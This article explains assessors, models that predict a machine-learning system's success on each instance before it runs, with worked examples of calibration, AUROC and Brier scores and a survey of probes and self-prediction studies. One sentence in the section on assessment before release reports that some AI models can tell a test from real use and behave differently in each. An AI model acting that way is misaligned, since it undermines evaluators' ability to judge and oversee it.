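# Predicting and Explaining the Failures of Machine-Learning Systems Before Their Outputs Are Used

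## Judging a system before relying on its answer

A machine-learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. To build one that recognises pedestrians, engineers collect thousands of street photographs, mark the pedestrians in them, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its predictions match the marks. The finished program is then used to find pedestrians in new photographs. Such programs translate text, read medical scans, help drive cars and, in the case of large language models, answer questions in ordinary prose.

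All machine-learning systems make mistakes, and a wrong answer often looks exactly like a right one, so a person who relies on a system needs some other way to tell when to trust it. One proposal is to build an assessor, a second model that learns from the system's past results and estimates, before the system runs, how well it will do on a given case. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) introduced the idea and proposed that every deployed system should have its own assessor.

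### Systems, instances and scores

A *system* is the machine-learning model whose success or failure someone wants to predict. An *instance* is one input or task, such as a single question or image. A *score* records how well the system did on one instance. It is often 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, but it can also be a quantity, such as the gap between an estimated house price and the real one. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing how well assessors anticipate the errors of language models, uses the broader word "validity" because the same methods can predict whether an output will be safe or unbiased as well as correct. An assessor can therefore predict only the kind of success that its builders chose to record.

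A benchmark is a fixed set of instances with known answers, and its average is the mean score over them. In a study of 41 language models by Pacchiardi and colleagues, the best model got about 75% right on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers law, engineering and other subjects. A buyer who knows that figure knows roughly how often the model succeeds on questions like these, but not which questions it gets wrong. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on designing software around unreliable models, shows why this matters with the example of a driverless train whose obstacle detector is right 99.99% of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. This is possible because wheelchair users may appear in fewer than one in 10,000 of the scenes the detector processes.

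### Four moments of assessment

People can judge a system at four points: before its release, before it runs on a given instance, after it has answered but before anyone acts on the answer, and after harm has occurred. People who judge it later have more evidence but less time to prevent harm.

Testing before release evaluates the system as a whole and can keep a poor one out of service. In the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, *Article 9* requires providers to test high-risk systems, a legal class that includes remote biometric identification, before they go on the market. Providers must test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand. Under *Article 113*, this duty does not apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Testers also have to guess which cases the system will meet later. The *International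 AI Safety Report* of 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, adds that some models can distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each.

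Once the system is in service, instances arrive one at a time, and the decision whether to run the system can be made for each one. The train's software, for instance, can check whether a camera image is very dark or blurry and, if so, switch to a backup or slow the train down instead of relying on the obstacle detector. The law also provides for a person to make this choice. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, requires that human overseers be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use" a high-risk system. An assessor works at this same point. Its forecast is anticipatory, meaning that it is made before the system has produced any output for the instance, so the assessor cannot examine the answer it is judging. Pacchiardi and colleagues bar the assessors in their benchmark from using that output, partly to avoid paying for runs that will predictably fail, and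 partly because a language model can produce a wrong answer that persuades whoever is checking it.

After the system has answered, a checker can examine the answer. For example, an email program that suggests replies can compare each suggestion with a list of banned words before the user sees it. *Article 14* also applies at this stage. It requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Some checks come later. In another example from *Planning for Mistakes*, a machine-learned model sets a train's speed, while a separate safety controller monitors a motion sensor and brakes if the train leans dangerously in a curve. By then the bad speed command has already taken effect, but nobody has been harmed.

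*Article 73*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. This may protect other people later, but it cannot undo the harm that has already occurred.

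Lolaev, Paul and Kim (2024) write in *Assessor Feedback Mechanism for Machine Learning Model* that it is essential to establish the accuracy of a system's expected output "prior to its deployment", at the very least by estimating the chance of success or failure for each instance. They use "deployment" loosely. It is best read as running a system on a single instance, so their case for early assessment concerns the moment just before the run. Before a system is released, the instances have not arrived, and nobody could assess them one by one. In the paper's procedure, each input goes first to the assessor, which either passes it to one of several systems already in service or rejects it.

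### An error is not yet an incident

An error is a wrong or unacceptable output, while an incident is an event in which the use of a system's output causes harm or nearly does. Either can occur without the other. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the manual for a public archive of incidents, gives an example of each. If a chatbot answers incorrectly but no one relies on the answer, the database's editors would not usually record an incident. If a swindler cheats someone using a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person, that is an incident even if the tool that made the deepfake worked as its designers intended. An assessor trained to predict whether the tool's imitation would be convincing would have correctly forecast success.

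Definitions of an incident differ on near misses. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to it. Atherton and McGregor count near harm as an incident, but only if something outside the system averted the harm. Under their definition, it is an incident if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard averted the harm. By the same reasoning, a case that a built-in assessor rejected in time would normally not appear in the database, which makes successful prevention hard to count.

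The OECD's definition covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system, so it too includes incidents in which nothing malfunctioned. A forecast of errors can help only with incidents that begin with an error, and only if someone acts on the forecast.

### Grading a forecast

For each instance, an assessor forecasts a success probability, the chance that the system's output will be correct or acceptable. Grading an assessor requires many forecasts and their outcomes, because a single forecast is hard to grade. If the assessor gave a 70% chance of success and the system failed, the forecast may still have been good, since about three in ten such cases should fail.

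Suppose a system reads the totals from photographed receipts, and an assessor makes a forecast for each of five receipts before the system runs. The figures are made up.

| Receipt | Success probability | Outcome (1 = right, 0 = wrong) | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

Probabilities are calibrated when they match the observed frequencies, so about 70% of the cases to which the assessor gives 70% should succeed. Here the five probabilities average 0.6, and the system read three of the five receipts correctly, which is also 0.6. The match is looser within groups. The three highest forecasts average 0.8, but the success rate for those receipts was 0.67. The two lowest average 0.3, and the success rate was 0.5. With only five receipts, gaps of that size could easily be chance, and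 a reliable check of calibration needs far more cases.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that the assessor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The three successes and two failures make six success-failure pairs. Receipts 1 and 2 rank above both failures, so four pairs are correct. Receipt 4, at 0.4, ranks above receipt 5 but below receipt 3, so one more is correct. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

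The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome, and lower is better. For receipt 3 the gap is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, and its square is 0.49. Over all five receipts the score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.94 / 5 = 0.188.

The three measures can give conflicting results. An assessor that gives every receipt a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the receipts succeed. But every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 and it cannot help anyone choose which receipts to check by hand. Its Brier score is 0.24. If all the probabilities from the assessor in the table were halved, the receipts would stay in the same order and the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.287, which is worse than 0.24. This would make no difference to a clerk who only wanted to check the riskiest receipts first, but a clerk who rejected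 everything below 50% would now reject all five.

Comparing Brier scores across systems also requires care. As Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, an assessor that always predicts the system's average success rate *q* gets a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*). That is 0.24 for a system that succeeds 60% of the time and 0.09 for one that succeeds 90% of the time. A score of 0.15 would therefore be respectable for the first system, but for the second it would be worse than always predicting the average success rate.

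### Two cars

Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate the value of a good forecast with two self-driving cars. One always detects pedestrians by day but often fails to at night. The other performs better overall, but its failures are random, so the driver never knows when to step in. They judge the first car safer because its failures are predictable.

Made-up numbers show how this is possible. Suppose each car encounters 1,000 pedestrians, 800 by day and 200 at night. The night-blind car detects everyone by day but misses 30% at night, or 60 people. The erratic car misses 2% at any hour, or 20 people. Without a human driver, the erratic car is better. But if a human who misses 1% of pedestrians takes over every night, the night-blind car's total drops from 60 to 2, while the erratic car's drops only from 20 to 18, because its 16 daytime misses remain. To catch those, the driver would have to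 watch the road all day without knowing when to step in.

The predictable, night-blind car has an advantage only if someone takes over at night. If the driver is asleep, or assumes that the car can cope, it kills more people than the erratic one. On these figures, the driver has to take over for at least 69% of the night-time pedestrians before the night-blind car kills fewer people than an unsupervised erratic one. Even a driver who takes over every time must hit fewer than one in ten of them for the car to keep its advantage.

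An assessor for each car would show the same contrast. The night-blind car's assessor could predict a 100% chance of success by day and 70% at night, which gives an AUROC of about 0.93. The erratic car's assessor could do no better than predict 98% every time, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Yet the erratic car's assessor has the lower, and therefore better, Brier score, about 0.02 compared with 0.042, because the erratic car fails less often.

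The erratic car's failures may look random only because nobody has yet found what they have in common, such as low sun or wet asphalt. As *Planning for Mistakes* points out, a machine-learned model usually makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input. Its mistakes also tend to cluster around particular kinds of input. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly argue that, with language models, uncertainty that at first seems due to chance can turn out to be a gap in knowledge once someone discovers the pattern. An assessor is a tool for finding such patterns. Lolaev and colleagues make the larger claim, which still needs examining, that assessing a system before it gives its output can prevent incidents.

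## Why average scores, a system's own confidence and human judgement are not enough

Building an assessor costs money, because someone has to run the system on many instances, mark the results and train a second model on them. This is worth doing only if the assessor forecasts better than what users already have: the system's average score, any confidence it reports, and their own judgement.

### The average score

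Someone who knows only a system's average score has to forecast the same chance of success for every instance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that averaged 79.8% on AIME, a set of competition problems in mathematics. The forecast would be 79.8% for both the easiest problem in the set and the hardest. The figure is also a poor guide to the model's average on other mathematical benchmarks.

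A forecast of this kind cannot rank instances. Every success ties with every failure, so the AUROC is 0.5, as it was for the receipts that all had a probability of 0.6. The AUROC is the same whether the system succeeds 99% of the time or 20% of the time.

The average does better on the Brier score. A forecast of 79.8% for every AIME problem scores 0.798 × 0.202, or about 0.16. Lower scores are better, so a more sophisticated forecast should score below this, but some do not.

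Systems with the same average score can fail in very different conditions. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues imagine six self-driving systems that each succeed 62.5% of the time. One fails on winding roads, another fails in fog, and two fail on particular combinations of bends and fog. The failures of the last two follow no simple pattern in either bends or fog. A driver who knew that a car failed only in fog could check the weather before setting off, but could not learn this from the 62.5% average.

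Computing a separate average for each subject or type of task works if the instances within each group are alike, but they may not be. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) compared different prediction tasks on the same dataset and found that language models' performance varied widely among them. Success on fields with known answers often did not carry over to a new field. If a tester splits the groups by enough features of each instance to make the averages useful, the resulting table is already a simple assessor.

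### Confidence that arrives with the answer

Many systems output a confidence value with each answer. A classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual conversion, softmax, raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The largest probability, called the maximum class probability, serves as the system's confidence.

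Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses, and its raw scores for one photograph are 5, 1 and 0. Raising *e* to each score gives 148.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 152.1. The classifier's confidence in "cat" is therefore 148.4 / 152.1, or about 98%.

That number can't help anyone decide whether to run the classifier, because the classifier has to process the whole photograph to produce the scores. The user can still withhold the answer, but only after spending the computation and time needed to get it.

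The classifier's confidence can also be high when its answer is wrong. Softmax compares the listed classes only with one another, so the three probabilities add up to 1 even for a photograph of a fox, which fits none of them. If the fox's ears and fur produce the same scores of 5, 1 and 0, the classifier again answers "cat" with 98% confidence. Training does little to prevent this, because it adjusts the probabilities only on the training photographs. A large model that classifies nearly all of those correctly can keep reducing its training error by making its probabilities more extreme, which leaves it overconfident on new photographs.

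Language models also compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. But the probability of a particular wording is not the probability that the statement is true, since a true statement can be worded in many ways. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. With no worked examples in the prompt, this confidence was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. It improved when the prompt included examples and several of the model's own answers to the same question for comparison.

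A separate model can judge an answer more accurately than the model that gave it. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma3-27B this kind of true-or-false question about its own answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 and differed from the observed success rate by about 20 percentage points on average. They also trained a smaller model on answers from eight language models, marked right or wrong. On Gemma's answers, this model had an AUROC of 0.87, and its probabilities differed from the observed success rate by about three points.

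Longer tasks leave more to check. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) studied language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. In one extreme example, the small model Qwen3.5-9B attempted a task 32 times and succeeded once, but when it judged its own attempts, it marked 31 as successes. Over a benchmark of 100 tasks, choosing the attempt that Qwen3.5-9B rated highest raised the success rate from 42% to 54%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 85%.

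### Self-prediction before the answer

A model can also forecast its success before it answers, which is when an assessor would make its forecast. In an early large experiment of this kind, Kadavath and colleagues had a language model with 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) answer each of many trivia questions 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added an output to the model and retrained the whole model so that this output gave the probability of "I know" from the question alone.

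On new trivia questions, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.86 and were well calibrated. On new kinds of task, the AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.69 for writing short Python programs, 0.62 for GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and 0.61 for LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. The Brier score on LAMBADA was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, because the model gave low probabilities almost everywhere.

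Adding LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python tasks to the training set raised the AUROC to 0.85 on LAMBADA and to 0.75 on GSM8K, which was still not in the training set. Kadavath and colleagues noted in a footnote that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it can answer the question itself. Later work has taken up this doubt.

#### Reading the forecast from inside

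Later researchers left the language model unchanged and trained only a probe, a small classifier whose inputs are the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes the question). Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly (*μ*<sub>true</sub>) and for those it got wrong (*μ*<sub>false</sub>), then calculated the direction from the second average to the first, *w* = *μ*<sub>true</sub> − *μ*<sub>false</sub>. A new question's score is the position of its activations along *w*, measured from the midpoint between the averages. A higher score means that the model is more likely to answer correctly.

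They compared the probe with an assessor that received only a numerical summary of the question's text, and with the confidence each model stated when asked for a figure from 0 to 100%. The probe and the assessor learned only from trivia questions. The table gives the mean AUROC over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Questions | Outside assessor | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
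| Trivia, as in training | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Winners of Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| School maths word problems | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the assessor outperformed the probe for five of the six models. On questions about people, cities and medals, which were not in either method's training data, the probe did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. Stated confidence was usually the weakest method, but for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, it reached 0.91 on simple arithmetic and outperformed both the assessor and the probe. No method did much better than guessing on the word problems. Training the probe on as few as 160 marked questions gave solid results.

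The probe's advantage over the assessor might come from private information the model has about its own abilities. It might also arise simply because a large language model's activations describe a question better than the assessor's summary does, in which case another model's activations would work equally well. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, predicting each model's success from its own activations and then from those of the other two. On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no clear advantage.

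One reason is that the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. When Ashuach and colleagues scored the probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on facts and none in mathematics. Some private information seems to exist, but most of what a probe picks up is also available from a different model. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) uses this overlap to predict the success of closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot see, from the activations of an open one.

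Xiao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama3-70B would answer it correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's were right 78.2% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama3-70B answered 78.3% of the benchmark's questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well as either model.

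A probe requires the model to process the question, though not to generate any text, and the person who builds the probe needs access to the model's activations.

Probes are also less accurate on models that reason at length before they answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with an adjustable amount of reasoning, would solve mathematical problems. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a simple probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as a sign that the information is still present, but in a form that a simple probe handles badly.

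#### Asking the model for a forecast

Anyone can ask a model how likely it is to succeed, without training it or having access to its activations. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models this question about each of 1,140 Python tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning so that the models could not solve a task before predicting the result. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models improved.

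In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered the models a series of nine contracts. A model earned a dollar if it accepted a task and solved it, lost a dollar if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn about 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts despite its losses, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made money, even though it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own forecasts, so they lost money because those forecasts were inflated.

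More recent models still overestimate how often they will succeed. Suvarna and colleagues asked models to forecast their chance of success before each command-line task on two benchmarks. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with openly available parameters, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

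On the easier benchmark, the models' forecasts had worse Brier scores than if each model's average success rate had been the forecast for every task. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, while the average would have scored 0.20 or better for GLM-5.2 and 0.25 or better for the small models. The models' forecasts may still have ranked the tasks usefully, which the average cannot do, but nobody should take the stated probabilities at face value.

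### People's forecasts

People also decide when to use a system, often after seeing only a few of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from the answers they have seen. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such responses on questions from 79 tasks. People did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that were likely to prompt a revision.

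They then trained BERT, a small language model, to imitate the participants, and compared the imitated beliefs with the performance of eight language models. If *b* is the believed probability that an answer will be correct, a correct answer earns *b* points and a wrong one earns *α*(1 − *b*). The weight *α* reflects how harmful a wrong answer is, and a person should use the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). This threshold is 50% for *α* = 1 and 99% for *α* = 99.

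At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. At 99% it came last with 0.379, behind much smaller models. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high. But the gap at 99% is small, since the best model scored only 0.392, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and from simulated beliefs. It is safer to conclude only that GPT-4's advantage disappeared at high stakes.

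Vafa and colleagues also explain how a better model can do worse when people decide what to use it for. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users correctly use it for nothing else. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its users see it solve the hard problems, assume it can solve the easier ones, and give it all three kinds. If they give it equal numbers of each, it fails on a third of them, while the first model never fails.

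Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise three other studies with discouraging results. In Carlini's 2024 forecasting challenge, people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than random guessing. Zhou and co-authors, writing in *Nature* the same year, found that human predictions became unreliable as systems became more capable. Steyvers and co-authors, who studied judgements made after the model had answered, found in 2025 that a model's explanations did not help people judge reliably whether its statement was correct, even when the model's internal probabilities were calibrated.

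People can get better at predicting a model's failures if someone shows them where it tends to fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 participants whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then taught them descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting failures, and the average gain was large compared with the differences between people.

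The gains were uneven. Participants' accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions that did not fit. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model, and there was no comparison group that repeated the questions without being taught. The study is reasonable evidence that people can learn a model's weak spots, but it does not establish how well the public would learn those of a current model.

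Experts may already have a useful sense of which tasks a model will do badly on. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments. The models' ratings of their own confidence, and of each question's difficulty and feasibility, predicted their accuracy poorly. Human experts' ratings predicted it better, with the models more accurate on questions that the experts considered easier and more feasible to predict.

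Human difficulty is a less dependable guide in mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems rated for difficulty from secondary-school students' results. The probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' results did. The correlation between the probe's predicted difficulty for the model and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 at the model's lowest reasoning setting to about 0.45 at its highest. Knowing which problems students find hard would therefore be less useful for predicting the model's failures when it reasons for longer.

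### Inside or outside the system

An average score discards the record of which instances the system got right, and neither a model's stated confidence nor a newcomer's guess uses that record. This is a good reason to train a predictor on the results of individual instances, but not by itself a reason to keep the predictor outside the system. A probe of the system's activations learns from the same kind of record, and Pacchiardi and colleagues' benchmark allows assessors to use activations as long as they do not use the system's output. On unfamiliar factual questions, predictors that used the system's internals usually did better than those that did not.

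An outside assessor can be used even when a system's owner keeps its activations secret, and it can reject an instance before the system processes it. It may also be easier to use across different kinds of system, since it needs only the instances and the system's scores on them.

A predictor's performance depends heavily on its training data, wherever the predictor is located. The probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia performed close to chance on maths word problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained theirs on mathematics and reached AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.85 on mathematics, depending on the model and its settings.

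Even a good predictor helps only someone who can choose what to do with each instance. A buyer who must send every instance to a single system, and cannot refuse any or have a person check them, should pick the system with the best average score on cases like their own.

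## How a separate model learns to predict success

An assessor trains on records of particular systems attempting particular instances, and it learns to predict the score in each record. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues defined it in 2022 as a conditional probability estimator, a model that estimates how likely a result is when certain facts are known. They wrote it as

*R̂*(*r* | *π*, *μ*)

where *π* is a profile of the system, *μ* is the situation it faces and *r* is the result. The bar means "given", and the hat marks an estimate. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, spell out the quantity behind the estimate:

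*R̂*(*r* | *π*, *μ*) ≈ Pr(*R*(*π*, *μ*) = *r*)

Here *R*(*π*, *μ*) is the score the system actually gets. If scores can only be 1 or 0, the success probability is *R̂*(*r* = 1 | *π*, *μ*). If the score is a quantity, a full assessor gives a probability for every possible value, though many assessors predict only a single value.

The title of the 2022 paper *Training on the Test Set* plays on a rule of machine learning. Engineers keep test instances out of a system's training because the system could memorise them, and its score would then overstate how well it does on new cases. An assessor trains on the results of those tests, but the rule still holds because the system itself never learns from the test instances. If the assessor were trained on results from the system's own training examples instead, it would overestimate the system's chance of success on new cases, since systems usually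 do better on examples they were trained on.

### What counts as an assessor

An assessor differs from other ways of judging a system in that it is anticipatory, standalone, granular and behavioural, and draws on a population of test results.

The assessor is anticipatory, so it cannot use the system's output. It is also standalone, meaning that it is a separate model and works without running the system. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, point out that this independence lets the assessor make its forecast before the system produces an output. It also lets an outside auditor build the assessor, using different data from those used to train the system.

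A granular forecast concerns one instance. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues give adding two numbers as an example of a task, and "1+1=" and "712+123=" as two instances of it. A forecast of a whole benchmark's score is therefore not granular, even when it comes early. For example, in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can predict benchmark results from a written description of the task and the experimental set-up. Such a forecast could help someone decide whether to run an experiment, but it does not predict which questions the system will get wrong.

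An assessor is behavioural because it learns from what systems did in tests. A verdict based only on design documents, or a mathematical proof that a program is correct, is not behavioural. A system's profile can still include facts about its design, commonly the number of parameters, but the assessor has to learn from test results how much they matter.

Drawing on a population means learning from many instances and, where possible, many systems. If 20 systems have failed on handwritten receipts, an assessor can reasonably predict that a similar system will fail on them too, even if that system has barely been tested. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues require many instances but treat multiple systems as optional, so a predictor built for a single system can still be an assessor.

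Some familiar tools meet most of these conditions. A system's confidence score is granular but not standalone, because the system has to compute it. The score also covers only what the system estimates. A language model may have well-calibrated probabilities for the next piece of text but no estimate of whether the finished text will be toxic. An assessor trained on toxicity scores can provide that estimate.

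The answer checker that Xiao and colleagues trained comes closer to meeting the conditions. It is separate from the models whose answers it checks, evaluates one answer at a time and learned from many results. It fails only the anticipatory condition, because it needs the answer as input.

A difficulty estimate is available before the run and applies to a single instance, but it contains no system profile, so its forecast is the same for a weak system and a strong one. If the estimate comes from human test-takers, it also doesn't draw on the behaviour of any machine. It can still be useful to an assessor as one feature of the instance.

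### From test results to forecasts

The first step in building an assessor is to collect records, each with a system, an instance and a score. In the made-up example below, two programs each read the totals from the same three photographed receipts.

| Record | Reader (parameters) | Receipt | Handwritten | Lines | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small (1 billion) | A | No | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | Large (10 billion) | A | No | 12 | 1 |
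| 3 | Small (1 billion) | B | Yes | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | Large (10 billion) | B | Yes | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | Small (1 billion) | C | Yes | 31 | 0 |
| 6 | Large (10 billion) | C | Yes | 31 | 0 |

The next step is to describe the systems and instances by features available without running either reader. The reader's features include its number of parameters, and the receipt's include its length and whether it contains handwriting. The correct total can't be a feature, because nobody will know it when a new receipt arrives.

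In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) assembled records of this kind for 26 language models on data wrangling, which here means converting dates, phone numbers and other entries into a standard format. Their system features included the model's identity, architecture and number of parameters. For each instance, they recorded the number of worked examples in the prompt and the answers to 54 yes-or-no questions about each piece of text in it, such as whether the text started with a digit. A prompt with two worked examples contains five pieces of text (two inputs, two outputs and the new input), so it has 270 of these yes-or-no features. The score was 1 if the model's output matched the correct text exactly and 0 otherwise.

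#### Keeping the test honest

The builder then sets some records aside to test the assessor. All records of the same instance have to go on the same side of the split. In the receipt example, the builder can use receipts A and B for training and receipt C for testing.

Suppose a simple assessor looks for training records with the same reader and the same kind of writing as the case it is forecasting. It counts the successes, then adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that it never forecasts certainty from a single case. For the small reader on receipt C, the only match is record 3, a failure, so the forecast is (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 1/3. For the large reader, the only match is record 4, a success, so the forecast is 2/3. Both readers failed on receipt C, so the squared errors are 0.11 and 0.44, and their average, the Brier score, is about 0.28. Always forecasting 75%, the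 success rate in the training records, would have scored 0.56.

Now suppose the builder splits the table row by row, and only record 6 ends up in the test set. The assessor has learned from record 5 that a 31-line receipt led to failure. If it matches records by length, its forecast for record 6 is 1/3, and the squared gap falls from 0.44 to 0.11. The gap shrinks because the assessor has recognised receipt C, which doesn't show that it would forecast better on new receipts. Both readers may have failed because of a coffee stain that none of the features describes, in which case the receipt's length wouldn't help predict failure on the next one.

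A description with hundreds of features can identify an instance almost as reliably as a name. Zhou and colleagues therefore put all records of the same prompt, across every model and number of worked examples, on the same side of the split, which left about 194,000 records for training and 38,000 for testing. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues split their data by instance identifier.

The number of records can overstate how much an assessor has to learn from. One dataset that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used contains 20,640 instances of Californian house-price data. They trained their systems on 70% of the instances and divided the rest 70/30 between training and testing the assessor, which left about 4,300 instances to train it. With 255 versions of the system, the assessor's training set has about 1.1 million records, all drawn from those same 4,300 instances.

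This kind of split tests an assessor on new instances of familiar tasks, attempted by familiar systems. A new system needs a profile that the assessor can use. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) proposes testing the new system on a small set of reference instances and using the results as its profile.

#### Training and checking calibration

Almost any standard learning method can fit the records. Zhou and colleagues used a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree applies a sequence of simple tests to the features, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. Tešić and colleagues mention two alternatives: logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The weights in logistic regression are easier to inspect, but Tešić and colleagues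 warn that they depend on the mix of test instances and do not measure a system's abilities directly.

The last step is to check the forecasts against the instances set aside. The Brier score can be split into calibration loss and refinement loss. Suppose an assessor forecasts an 80% chance of success for each of 100 receipts, and the reader gets 70 of them right. The calibration loss is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed rate, (0.8 − 0.7)², or 0.01. The refinement loss is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and arises because the assessor gave the 70 successes and the 30 failures the same forecast. The two losses add up to a Brier score of 0.22.

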